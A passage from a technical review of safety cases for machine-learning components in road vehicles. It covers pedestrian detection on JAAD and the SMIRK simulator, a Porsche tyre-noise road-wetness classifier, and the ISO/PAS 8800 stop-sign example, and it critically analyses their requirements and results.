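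Gauerhof and colleagues derive the 50 metres from the braking distance. They assume that comfortable braking on a damp road slows a car by about 20 km/h every second, so a car at 60 km/h stops in three seconds, and they put the distance at around 50 metres. That is how far the car would travel in three seconds without braking. If it slows down steadily, it needs only 25 metres. The requirement is still usable, since the other 25 metres leave a second and a half to react, but the derivation does not include reaction time. The longer distance also makes detection harder, because a pedestrian at 50 metres is half as tall in the image as one at 25.

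The one-in-five rule depends on the rest of the system. The car's computer may be too slow to find every object in every frame, and the component that receives the detections ignores changes that last a single frame. If the rule applies to every run of five frames, it rules out two misses in a row, which the 2018 validation targets allowed. The 50-centimetre figure is a judgement about what leaves enough margin.

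Another 14 requirements cover the data, under the same four properties that AMLAS uses. Some are precise. For example, a labelled box must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that does so. But all five completeness requirements specify a "sufficient range" of something, such as distances or weather, without defining what is sufficient.

### What the recorded video could confirm

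The model combines SqueezeNet, the network from the occlusion experiment, with a second network that proposes where objects might be. Gauerhof and colleagues trained it on JAAD, a public collection of street videos from North America and Europe. According to Gauerhof's dissertation, the collection contains 346 clips and about 82,000 images. The team then compared the data and the model with the requirements.

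| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image format and camera position match the car's | Met | Similar resolution, and a camera just below the mirror instead of just above it |
| Crossings of British types | Not met | No British locations and no pelican crossings |
| Pedestrians likely to use British crossings | Not met | No umbrellas, waterproof jackets or people with disabilities, and gaps in skin colour and ethnicity |
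| Distances up to those needed for the decision to stop | Not met | Most pedestrians are very close to the car |
| Effects of component failures | Not met | No such images |
| Range of weather, light and pedestrians | Partly met | Rain and snow, but no fog, sunset or running pedestrians |
| Range of occlusion | Partly met | Gates and cars hide some pedestrians, but more examples may be necessary |
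| Accurate labels | Could not be checked | Little information on how the labellers worked |
| Balance between classes and features | Could not be checked | Nobody recorded how many images show each feature |
| At most one miss in five frames | Could not be checked | No access to software that would produce the evidence |
| Performance throughout the ODD | Could not be checked | Five locations, with most videos from one of them |
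| Performance despite component failures | Could not be checked | No images from worn cameras and no validated model of wear |

Gauerhof and colleagues report no result for the 50-centimetre limit. Only the camera requirements clearly passed, and the verdict on image format is generous because it relies on resolution. The JAAD cameras were consumer models, and Gauerhof and colleagues warn that different lenses distort images differently. It is also hard to establish what the videos contain, since the paper reports no fog but Gauerhof's dissertation lists fog among the weather conditions.

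The model's reported log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of confidence settings, was 29% for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels, but it varied a lot with size and occlusion.

| Height in the image (pixels) | Not hidden | 25–75% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.8% | 54.1% | 62.2% |
| 75–100 | 20.2% | 28.9% | 36.5% |
| 100–200 | 8.0% | 16.1% | 25.7% |
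| 200–400 | 7.5% | 13.2% | 19.1% |
| 400–600 | 10.8% | 21.2% | 31.0% |

Gauerhof and colleagues do not say whether the detector meets the main requirement, but it almost certainly does not. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, as in the earlier examples, an adult 1.75 metres tall is 35 pixels tall at 50 metres. That is smaller than any pedestrian in the table, and the miss rate for the smallest group there is 47%. A detector with a miss rate that high would often miss more than one frame in five.

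A breakdown of results by weather can mean little, as the results for snow show. For unobstructed pedestrians between 50 and 75 pixels tall, the miss rate in snow was 39%, lower than the overall rate. But the snow in these videos was only lying on the ground, so the result doesn't measure detection when snow is falling in front of the camera.

Gauerhof and colleagues conclude that a public data set like JAAD cannot satisfy the requirements, and say they expected this. The exercise was still useful because it showed that the data contain no pelican crossings, which an average miss rate would not have revealed, and where the team would have to collect new data. In later work on the same detector, Gauerhof looked for errors that recur through a video sequence and sorted them into ten categories, which can serve as known triggering conditions.

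### SMIRK: a complete case for an empty road

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) adapted many of these requirements for an emergency braking system. They used ISO 21448 for the whole system and AMLAS for the pedestrian recognition component, and published the code and the safety case. They believe theirs is the first complete application of AMLAS by a team that does not include its inventors.

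SMIRK runs only in a commercial simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC. Borg and colleagues chose a minimal ODD to make a complete safety case feasible. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road with clear markings, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

The system works in five steps:

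1. A radar tracks objects ahead. If the car is less than four seconds from hitting one, the system takes the latest camera image.
2. YOLOv5s, a small version of the detector in the stop-sign example, checks the image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. Simple rules exclude impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
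5. If confidence is high enough after these checks, the car brakes at full force.

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar object. SMIRK then rejects the object and leaves the driver in control instead of braking. It continues to reject that object whatever later images show. Borg and colleagues disabled the anomaly detector for objects closer than 10 metres because it was unreliable at that range.

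All the training and test images come from the simulator. Eight human figures each move through 616 scenarios, which vary in speed, direction and distance, and five basic shapes, such as cones and cubes, move through 20 scenarios each. The simulator identifies which pixels belong to each figure, so nobody has to label the images by hand. Borg and colleagues used each figure in only one of the three data sets.

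| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This means verification tests performance on unfamiliar appearances. But the data are required to include every type of pedestrian in the ODD, and the development data contain no children or construction workers, so the three sets meet this requirement only when combined.

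### Results, overall and by type of pedestrian

The independent verification used 208,884 images. Borg and colleagues report results for the detector alone and for the detector with the safeguard.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
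| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50. The slowest image took 52 milliseconds, about half the time allowed. The first two rates in the table are shares of all images, including those with no pedestrian. Among images that contain one, SMIRK with the safeguard detected 98.0% within 80 metres, so the table understates its performance on the first requirement.

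The detector alone exceeds the limit on false positives. On the verification data, it made 330 within 80 metres, about half of them pyramids and half children. The safeguard rejected all the shapes and reduced the total to 23, but missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972, or nine more misses for every false positive removed.

Miss rates calculated from the published counts show who these pedestrians were.

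| Pedestrians in the verification data | Missed by detector alone | Missed with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Within 50 m | 0.19% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 80 m | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Running | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Touching the edge of the image | 16% | 22% |
| Woman | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Construction worker | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |

SMIRK missed the child in only 0.6% of images within 80 metres, although Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome group. Of the 4,329 images in which SMIRK missed the child, 4,035 show the child more than 80 metres away, where the child covers few pixels and the requirements do not apply.

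The construction worker is a more serious problem. The pedestrian detector alone missed him in 54 images, but SMIRK with the safeguard missed him in 2,600. This increase accounts for 92% of the misses the safeguard added. He is the only man in the verification data, so the paper reports his results under "males". The anomaly detector probably rejects him because his work clothes look unlike anything in the training data.

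The counts imply that about 2,590 of these misses were within 50 metres. If the road worker appears in a third of the pedestrian images at that range, SMIRK missed him about 9% of the time, which is above the 7% limit. Another requirement, which reviewers added during a formal inspection, is that SMIRK shall identify pedestrians within 50 metres irrespective of their appearance. Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SMIRK meets all the requirements. It does meet the 7% limit for the data as a whole, but a higher miss rate for road workers would matter because they spend much of their time on roads.

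The group of pedestrians at the edge of the image has the highest miss rate. Borg and colleagues use "occluded" for these pedestrians, who are entering or leaving the camera's view rather than hidden behind an object. Nothing on this road could hide anyone, so the results do not cover a child stepping out from behind a parked car.

### One requirement from hazard to test result

The limit on repeated misses shows how much judgement goes into a documented chain of requirements.

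1. At a workshop, engineers from all the partner organisations identified a missed pedestrian as a hazard. They rated its severity very high and its controllability high, because the driver can still brake. This is a common way to rate a driver aid, but emergency braking matters most when the driver has not noticed the pedestrian.
2. The system requirement is that SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
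3. For the ML component, this becomes a requirement to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar gives less than four seconds to a collision. The four seconds come from an earlier research system, and Borg and colleagues checked them against braking distances.
4. The numerical version allows at most one miss in five consecutive images, in 99% of such sequences. The one-in-five rule comes from the crossing study, where five images last a sixth of a second. SMIRK takes ten images a second, so five last half a second, and a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres in that time. Borg and colleagues give no reason for the 99%.
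5. A table that links the model's requirements to those for the data marks this one as unrelated to the data.
6. Engineers from Infotiv, a partner company that had not worked on the model, tested it on the verification data. More than one miss occurred in 0.13% of sequences without the safeguard and in 2.3% with it.
7. The results compare these figures with a limit of 3% and conclude that SMIRK meets the requirement.

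But a requirement for 99% of sequences permits failures in only 1%, so SMIRK with its safeguard, at 2.3%, fails the requirement as written, though it would pass with a limit of 3%. The 3% may be a slip, since the paper does not explain it. A sequence fails only if several misses come close together, which is also the pattern that can cause a collision.

The fifth step also looks wrong. Most of the additional misses involve a type of pedestrian absent from the development data, so this requirement depends heavily on the data. If the table had included that dependence, somebody might have asked whether the anomaly detector's training data needed to include work clothes.

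The other limits are also poorly justified. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the 7% is the remainder. Borg and colleagues checked that SMIRK could achieve 93%, which shows that the limit is realistic but not that a system meeting it is safe enough. None of the limits is based on an acceptable number of collisions.

### Tests of the whole braking system

Borg and colleagues also tested the complete system by driving it towards pedestrians. They defined 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and direction, and chose 25 scenarios that cover every pair of values. The runs may not have achieved that coverage, because the car's reported initial speed was outside the planned range in about half of the scenarios. One run planned for 15 to 20 metres a second started at 3.7.

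SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres a second before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed from 16.00 to 15.99 metres a second before the impact.

The last figure is strange because the two were about a second apart, and a car braking at 8 m/s² slows by 8 m/s in that time. SMIRK may have sent the brake signal immediately, but the brakes barely slowed the car before the impact, and Borg and colleagues do not explain why. The test still counts as passed because its criterion is that SMIRK starts to brake.

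In 13 further scenarios, a basic shape was on a collision course, and SMIRK never braked for it. Borg and colleagues repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% and report that SMIRK passed these too.

### What the SMIRK team learned

The project took two years and produced the 34 documents and other items that AMLAS prescribes. Borg and colleagues report no costs or working hours, but they stress that the safety case was large even for this very restricted ODD. A real street would add other road users, darkness, rain and parked cars, and each would need its own data, tests and arguments.

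The industrial partners did not want their names anywhere that could suggest liability, and legal discussions threatened to stall the project. The team therefore removed most of the information about which partner had done what. They accept that this weakens the work. The missing information would be a larger problem in a commercial safety case, where an assessor needs to know whether competent people did the analysis.

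None of the partners offered to host the 185 gigabytes of images either. AI Sweden, a national non-profit organisation, eventually agreed to do so. Borg and colleagues describe the data as public, but AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* offers the data to the organisation's partners and gives the size as 120 gigabytes.

ISO 21448 and AMLAS worked well together. The team used ISO 21448 for the hazard analysis and initial requirements, then repeated both processes as tests revealed problems. They could also start with an informal prototype and still use what they learned from it. The anomaly detector needed several attempts. At first it received the whole image, but the background was so much larger than the object that a cone hardly changed the result. Cropping the image to the detected object and stretching the crop to a standard shape worked best.

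Borg and colleagues found that standards such as ISO 21448 say what a developer must provide but leave the details to each project. Three of those details caused particular trouble:

- Nobody could say which images without pedestrians the data should include. A real camera records dustbins, dogs and road signs without anyone planning it, but a simulator shows only what somebody has put there. The detector learned to distinguish people from shapes only after the team had added images of cylinders. How to specify such data for a simulator remains an open question.
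- The usual definition of a false positive confused people. If the detector draws a box that overlaps the labelled one by less than half, it counts as a false positive, even if a real pedestrian is there and the car should brake. The team had to distinguish these cases from unnecessary braking.
- Choosing the best of several trained models requires a single score. YOLOv5's default score mostly rewards boxes that fit tightly. The team replaced it with a simpler measure that they could explain in the safety case.

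### From the simulator to a real road

Recorded video and simulation have almost opposite weaknesses. JAAD's videos show real people on real streets but do not provide the evidence for most of the requirements. The simulator provides exact distances and positions, continuous sequences and unlimited repetitions. Borg and colleagues could therefore test every numerical limit, but their results apply only to a simulated road.

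The two cases also differ in how much a reader can check. Gauerhof and colleagues cover only requirements, data and learning, and leave verification and deployment for later. SMIRK's documentation covers the process from hazards to tests of the whole system. It is detailed enough for an outsider to find the problems with the construction worker and the changed limit, which is a strong reason to publish safety cases. But workshops and peer review were the only evaluation of the case, and neither seems to have caught these problems.

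AI Sweden writes that the documents are "proof" that SMIRK's ML component has achieved its safety goals. RISE, the Swedish research institute that led the project, is more careful, stating that nobody may use SMIRK in a real vehicle under any circumstances. Its caution is justified, because the scenery hardly changes apart from moving clouds. All the human figures have the same radar signature, and all the basic shapes share another, simpler one. The verification images of people come from three figures in 1,848 scenarios, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent images would.

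Even a different simulator might change the results. In earlier work, some of the same researchers ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results. Borg and colleagues have not systematically analysed which parts of the case would hold for a real car. They believe the requirements would carry over, and that data management and deployment would change most.

A developer would have to show that the simulated results predict real ones before using them for a real road. They could repeat some of the scenarios on a test track with a dummy and compare the miss rates. Borg and colleagues recommend comparisons of this kind. *PCICF* (2025) instead compares real crossings in a public video data set with patterns from MoreSMIRK, which extends the SMIRK data to several pedestrians. This can help developers find out which simulated situations occur in traffic, but they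 would still need to measure how well a detector handles the real versions.

Failures in the simulator are probably more informative than successes. If the safeguard rejects a construction worker in perfect light on an empty road, a developer has good reason to test real work clothes first. The low miss rate for the woman in business clothes is much weaker evidence of a low miss rate for women on a busy street in the rain.

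## A chassis control function using an explainable model

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (Burton, Kurzidem et al., 2021) describes a safety case that the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and Porsche developed for a component that decides from the sound of the tyres whether the road is dry. This task is much easier than finding pedestrians in camera images, which is close to the hardest task that car makers give to machine learning. The component uses a learning method whose decisions engineers can inspect, and much of the safety argument depends on those inspections being possible.

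### A wet road that sounds dry

Microphones in the wheel housings record road noise, and the component uses this to classify the surface in real time as dry or not dry. Dry means there is no material between tyre and road. The chassis and powertrain controllers use the classification as additional information about grip, for example to adapt the suspension or the spoiler.

Porsche already sells a similar system. According to Porsche's *High driving stability even in the rain* (2019), Wet Mode in the 911 uses acoustic sensors to detect spray, then makes stability and traction control intervene earlier. Burton and colleagues do not say whether their component belongs to Wet Mode. It may not, because HELLA (2019), which supplies the Wet Mode sensor, describes it as a "Structural Health and Knock Emission" sensor, not a microphone.

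If the component reports a dry road as not dry, the car is more cautious than it needs to be, which violates no safety goal. If it reports a wet road as dry, the controllers may rely on grip that the tyres do not have. In an earlier version, the vehicle-level function limited the effect of a wrong answer, so the component needed only ordinary quality management. The developers later considered relaxing those limits to get more benefit from the component, which led to a new ASIL B requirement that the component shall not report "dry" when the road is not dry.

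The paper does not give the ratings behind ASIL B, which is two steps below the maximum. They could be a fatal crash (S3) in a fairly common situation (E3) that most drivers could control (C2).

A component that always outputs "not dry" would meet the requirement but be useless, so the developers have to balance safety against how often the component recognises a dry road.

### How the model decides

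The learning method is called Adaptive Generalised Learning Vector Quantisation (AGLVQ). It works as follows:

1. Software reduces a stretch of sound to features, a list of numbers that engineers designed to describe it.
2. Training produces prototypes, which are typical examples of each class in terms of the same features, and tries to keep the two classes far apart.
3. A threshold sets how far a sound may be from the dry prototype and still count as dry.
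4. Training also fits a polynomial that shifts the dry prototype to suit the current situation.
5. In the car, the software shifts the prototype and measures the straight-line distance from it to the current sound. If the distance is within the threshold, the answer is "dry".

Suppose there are only two features, with the dry prototype at (4, 1) and a threshold of 1. A sound at (4.3, 1.4) counts as dry because it is 0.5 from the prototype, but a sound at (4.2, 2.5) does not because it is 1.51 away.

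The prototypes have the same form as the processed sound, so acoustics experts could check whether they showed the known properties of dry and wet roads. Such inspection is mostly not useful for opaque models. Engineers could also study the region that counts as dry, and they found that in some situations the polynomial moved the dry prototype towards sounds from roads that were not dry. If it moved the prototype in the example to (4.5, 1.8), the second sound would be 0.76 away and the car would treat the road as dry. A test set without that situation would not have revealed this fault.

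Burton and colleagues also argue that small changes in the input cannot cause large changes in the result, as they can in a neural network. If the features move by 0.3, for example, the distance to a fixed prototype changes by at most 0.3. The second sound therefore cannot be classified as "dry" unless its features move by at least 0.51 or the prototype moves.

Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, proved a general result of this kind for models that choose the class of the nearest prototype. For an input *x*, no change smaller than the following margin can alter the answer:

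margin = ½ × (distance from *x* to the nearest prototype of any other class − distance from *x* to the nearest prototype)

Computing the margin takes one extra arithmetic operation. Three methods that give comparable guarantees for neural networks needed between 100 and about 100,000 runs of the network per image. But the margin's guarantee covers only changes in the features, and a small change in the raw sound might change the features a lot.

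The margin can also be small. *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues, 2019) tested the basic method on handwritten digits. With one prototype per digit, it classified 83% correctly, against 99% for a small neural network, and fooling either model took about the same size of change to a typical image. With 128 prototypes per digit, accuracy rose to 95% and the change needed to fool the model grew by about 40%. But inspecting that model would mean looking at 1,280 prototypes.

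### Additions to the ISO 26262 process

The ordinary ASIL B work still covers hardware faults and programming errors. Burton and colleagues made four additions, mostly based on ISO/PAS 21448, the forerunner of ISO 21448.

| Phase | Addition | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Item definition | A domain analysis of everything that affects the sound | The component can be wrong without any fault, and its requirements lack a precise definition |
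| Design | An analysis of the learning method's weaknesses, leading to requirements for the classifier or for monitors | Some errors come from the method and the trained model |
| Verification and validation | Checks that the domain analysis is complete enough | Unknown triggering conditions may remain |
| Safety case | A GSN argument that the measures are sufficient | The standards give no specific guidance on machine learning |

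The safety case for the classifier could not rely on the methods in ISO 26262's tables, so the developers had to justify their own. They went through the phases repeatedly because using a different microphone, for instance, changes which environmental conditions they have to analyse.

The domain analysis identified three main influences on the sound: the tyres, the road surface and the medium through which the sound travels. The team divided these into properties, such as the tyres' rubber mixture, pressure and dimensions. Even this simple function had too many combinations to test, as with the stop signs.

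The team used expert knowledge to decide which properties mattered and whether they depended on each other. For tyre dimensions, it tested only the smallest and largest sizes, because it found no interaction with other properties that would affect performance. This is a reasonable way to keep testing feasible, but the safety case then depends on the experts being right about interactions.

A test plan that varied one property at a time could miss an interaction between tyre type and water depth. Schmiedel (2023), in *Indirekte Schätzung des Fahrbahnnässegrads zur Detektion von gefährlichen Fahrzuständen*, a dissertation on estimating road wetness, used vibration sensors to detect water that the tyres throw against the car. With 0.6 millimetres of water on a test rig, summer and winter tyres gave similar signals, but with 1 millimetre the winter tyre's signal was clearly stronger. Microphones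 may respond differently from vibration sensors.

The model's dry region is a ball, so if two sounds count as dry, every sound on the straight line between them does too. Two sounds outside the ball, however, can have a dry sound between them. In the example, (2.5, 1) and (5.5, 1) are both "not dry", but the point halfway between them is the dry prototype. Correct answers for the smallest and largest tyres on a wet road therefore do not guarantee a correct answer for a medium tyre. Engineers would also need to know how the sound changes with tyre size.

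### Evidence without published error rates

The top claim is that the classifier meets its technical requirements, especially the one against false reports of a dry road. Its sub-claims concern the team's understanding of the domain, the potential of AGLVQ, the training data, the performance of the trained model, and its robustness to changes such as a different vehicle configuration. Tests from the earlier version supplied some of the evidence but left gaps, because nobody had planned them around these claims. The team used four kinds of evidence:

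- **Analysis.** Engineers examined the prototypes and the strengths and weaknesses of AGLVQ. They also calculated the losses from data compression and checked that signal processing did not make dry and wet roads look alike.
- **Simulation.** They added noise to recorded and synthetic signals to see whether the answers stayed the same.
- **Structured tests.** The test cases covered the known properties in the domain model and difficult cases from earlier drives.
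- **Field tests.** Cars drove on test tracks and public roads. If the domain model could not explain an anomaly, the team extended the model.

The field tests are probably the most important check on the experts' assumptions. The signal from the wheel arch rose with speed on Schmiedel's test rig, but on a real car it levelled off and then fell, which Schmiedel attributes to air turbulence and a film of water that cushioned the sensor. An analysis based only on the rig would have got the effect of high speed wrong.

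Several limits on the output make a false "dry" less likely. The component combines samples from several microphones over several time steps before it reports "dry", and it chooses "not dry" if they conflict. It can also report that it has no valid answer when a sound is ambiguous, and the car then behaves cautiously. These measures help with brief disturbances such as loose gravel, but they help less with an unusual tyre, since a car normally has the same tyre model on at least two wheels.

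The team also proposed a monitor for unfamiliar sounds and a better estimate of uncertainty, because distance from the prototype does not fully account for how the features relate to each other. The paper reports no results for either.

The paper also gives no error rates, quantities of training data, test distances or threshold values. One acceptance criterion requires a "certain class-wise accuracy" on all validation data sets, but the paper doesn't state the value. Burton and colleagues call their safety case convincing, yet they say it is still an open question what statistical performance a developer should demonstrate and when testing may stop. They also recommend an assessment by a qualified third party. Their evidence supports the claim that AGLVQ suits the task, but without figures an outsider cannot judge how often the car will mistake a wet road for a dry one.

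A single accuracy for "not dry" would also be hard to interpret. The class includes everything from a damp patch to ice, and damp roads are probably the hardest to recognise and the least dangerous. Schmiedel's underbody sensors could hardly distinguish damp roads from dry ones. As with the pedestrians at dusk, the score would depend on the mix of conditions in the test data.

### What is easier than with a camera

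Engineers know a good deal about how water changes tyre noise, so the inputs have a physical meaning that a single pixel lacks, which makes them easier to understand. *Water Music*, an article in Porsche's magazine Christophorus, explains that Wet Mode can ignore sand and pebbles because they produce a different frequency pattern.

The component also always has a safe answer available, unlike an emergency braking system, where failing to brake and braking without need can both cause a crash. It can usually wait for more samples before it reports "dry", because a road surface often stays the same for several seconds, whereas a car approaching a pedestrian has much less time.

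Correct labels are easier to obtain. A team can wet a test track and give every recording from it the same label, or let another sensor label the data. *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (Hariharan, Basiri and Singh, 2026) used an optical sensor to label about 30 hours of driving automatically, but left out wet roads, partly because it had no way to measure water depth. Labels for Porsche's component matter most at the boundary between damp and dry.

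### When a simpler model is good enough

Hariharan and colleagues compared a neural network with a simpler model, an ensemble of decision trees. Both had to distinguish dry or damp roads from snow and ice during steady driving. The decision trees used four quantities that engineers already associated with slippery roads, such as how quickly wheel slip changes, while the neural network received 13 raw signals.

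| Model | Slippery samples recognised | Dry or damp samples recognised | Steering angles allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees with four features | 92% | 98% | Up to 10 degrees |
| Neural network with 13 signals | 89% | 98.9% | Up to 45 degrees |

The simpler approach did slightly better on slippery roads but works in a narrower range of driving conditions. Both sets of figures are probably too high, because the samples overlap heavily in time and Hariharan and colleagues assigned each one separately to the training or test data, so nearly identical samples could end up in both. Even so, the results suggest that a neural network offers little advantage when engineers already know what to measure.

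The difference is large for ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the basic prototype method misclassified 51% of images and its best variant 41%, while two neural networks in the same comparison misclassified 18% to 20%. Saralajew and colleagues expect further problems with larger images unless engineers first design suitable features, which is most of the difficulty in recognizing pedestrians.

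The tyre component has a milder version of the same limitation. With a single dry prototype, it generalises poorly to completely new road surfaces. It will often classify an unfamiliar dry road as "not dry", which is safe but makes the function less useful. The developers can raise the threshold or shift the prototype to recognise more dry roads, but both changes can also cause more wet roads to be classified as dry. The polynomial was meant to recognise more dry roads, and it introduced the fault that the engineers found.

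Another option is to keep a complex detector and train a simple model to explain it. In *Safety Assessment*, Kurzidem, Misik and colleagues (2022) trained random forests (ensembles of decision trees) to predict how reliable the outputs of a YOLOv5 object detector would be. The forests predicted the detector's confidence scores reliably only under certain conditions. They predicted errors in the position and size of its boxes reliably only when those errors were small, but a safety case needs the explanation most when the errors are large.

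Developers should therefore try a simpler model before a neural network when a function has well-understood signals and a safe default. A simpler model does not replace the safety case for a camera, but it could support one. Hariharan and colleagues note that current emergency braking systems calculate as if the road were dry. In the earlier pedestrian example, the limit on consecutive misses was much stricter on a wet road, and a road-surface component could report which limit applies. If the component wrongly reported a dry road, the car could brake too late for a pedestrian, so the component would need a new hazard analysis and possibly a higher ASIL.

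## ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469: standards written for AI

The developers of the tyre-noise component had to justify their own methods because the standards they followed gave no specific guidance on machine learning. In 2024, standards committees published two documents that deal with AI directly. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions in any industry and helps developers decide how far IEC 61508 still applies.

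### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It applies to electrical and electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. It focuses on machine learning but, according to ISO's catalogue entry, does not cover particular methods such as deep neural networks in detail. If a car relies on a detector in a roadside camera, the specification covers the interaction between the car and the detector, but not how the detector is developed.

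ISO issues a publicly available specification (PAS) to meet an urgent need, before reaching the wider agreement that an International Standard requires. Within six years, ISO must convert the PAS into another kind of document or withdraw it. Conformity is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. ISO 21448 also began as a PAS, in 2019.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers adapt the relevant clauses of ISO 26262 to deal with malfunctions of the AI system, such as a memory fault that corrupts a network's weights, and extend the concepts of ISO 21448 to deal with insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a model of the causes of insufficiencies, which developers use to derive requirements and countermeasures. It also covers some functions outside the scope of ISO 21448, which applies only where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings. ISO's example is an engine control unit that uses AI to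 optimise its performance.

The older standards still govern hazard analysis. A team developing a stop-sign detector therefore receives its safety requirements from the engineers responsible for the encompassing system, ISO's term for the larger system that contains the AI, such as the whole driving platform.

### The lifecycle, phase by phase

A month after ISO/PAS 8800 was published, Hawkins (2025) worked through an example for BSI in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The example is the AMLAS stop-sign detector, and Hawkins was also the first author of the 2021 AMLAS guidance.

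| Phase | What developers do | In BSI's example |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance argument | Build and evaluate an argument specific to the project | Five fragments of an argument |
| Requirements | Refine the requirements they receive and report where the AI system falls short | Three limits for the component, two for the model |
| Architecture and development | Justify the choice of technology and add measures against its errors | A YOLO detector, an image filter and a development log |
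| Data | Manage the data set throughout its life and analyse its gaps | Five requirements and about 52,000 images |
| Verification and validation | Test the component, the integrated AI system and its effect in the encompassing system | Component tests only |
| Safety analysis | Look for the causes and effects of errors | No separate analysis |
| Operation | Collect field data, reassess the argument, retrain and approve again | Nothing |
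| Tools | Justify confidence in the software used for development | Nothing |

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the lifecycle as an iterative process based on the V-model and applies it to an automated driving feature. The paper puts the assurance argument and the safety requirements before data and model development. This order should help because developers then know what evidence they need before they collect it. Insufficiencies found during operation are also inputs to the requirements, so the requirements can change after the cars are on the road.

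The duty to report shortfalls is probably the biggest departure from ordinary software development. If a brake controller violates a requirement, a programmer corrects the code, but developers of a learned model may have to accept that it meets a requirement for only part of its input space, and must then tell the engineers of the encompassing system which part. If the stop-sign detector works well enough only in light fog, for example, the engineers can forbid automated driving in thicker fog or let the car look up stop signs on a map, and change the detector's requirement accordingly.

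Developers must analyse whether gaps in the data set could cause a safety requirement to be violated, and then specify countermeasures. This is more useful than a general demand for complete data. For instance, if the data set has no images of stop signs behind branches, developers must consider what the car would do at such a sign, and then either collect more images or compensate elsewhere.

Some of the test methods come directly from Part 6 of ISO 26262, including boundary values and equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that software should treat alike. This agrees with Salay and colleagues' finding that most black-box methods still work for a learned model. Every test case also needs a pass/fail criterion.

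ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate clause on the phase after release, covering field data, periodic reassessment of the safety argument, and retraining followed by new validation and approval. This is one area where the standard goes further than AMLAS, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises for concentrating on development.

### New problems with the stop-sign detector

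Most of the numbers in BSI's example are the same as those in AMLAS, including the 95% detection rate within 80 metres and the mean average precision of 0.90. The example also has the same weakness, because a mean average precision score cannot guarantee that three separate limits are met.

The requirement on false signs is that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that it must report nothing in more than 99% of frames without a stop sign. But a supplier could read the sentence as permission to report a false sign in up to 99% of frames, or as a limit on the detector's confidence value. The journal version of AMLAS is clearer because it requires the probability of a false report to be below 1%.

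The 95% requirement can also be read in two ways. If it applies to all frames together, a detector can meet it by finding 19 of every 20 signs in every frame and never finding the twentieth. With that detector, a car that passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles would miss five. A detector that fails to find each sign in one frame out of 20 gets the same score, but would probably not miss any sign completely. The requirement is supposed to follow from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, but Hawkins doesn't give that number.

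In BSI's version, a filter in front of the detector can reject a frame because it is too dark or noisy or because the camera has dead pixels. The filter works like an assumption in a safety contract, since the detector has to perform well only on the frames that pass. A rejected frame can also trigger a safe state in the car. However, Hawkins does not specify whether a rejected frame counts as a missed sign. If it does not, a stricter filter could improve the detector's score without helping the car find any more signs.

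The data come from German roads and contain 43 classes of sign. Hawkins requires the data to include every viable combination of conditions for every class. With 1,728 combinations and 43 classes, there are 74,304 possible cases. Even at one image per case, 52,000 images could cover all the viable ones only if at least 30% of the 74,304 cannot occur. The published table for the distribution of images over the conditions contains dashes instead of counts. Another requirement is that the data contain equal numbers of every sign in the British traffic sign regulations, which list far more than 43.

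A generative AI model produces the synthetic images of rain and glare, and the team checks random samples of them. ISO excludes specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods, so the developers would need their own argument that the synthetic rain is close enough to real rain.

As in AMLAS, the chosen model meets its required score up to a haze strength of 0.5. If that is not enough for the intended roads, Hawkins suggests renegotiating the requirement so that the car operates only up to a certain level of fog.

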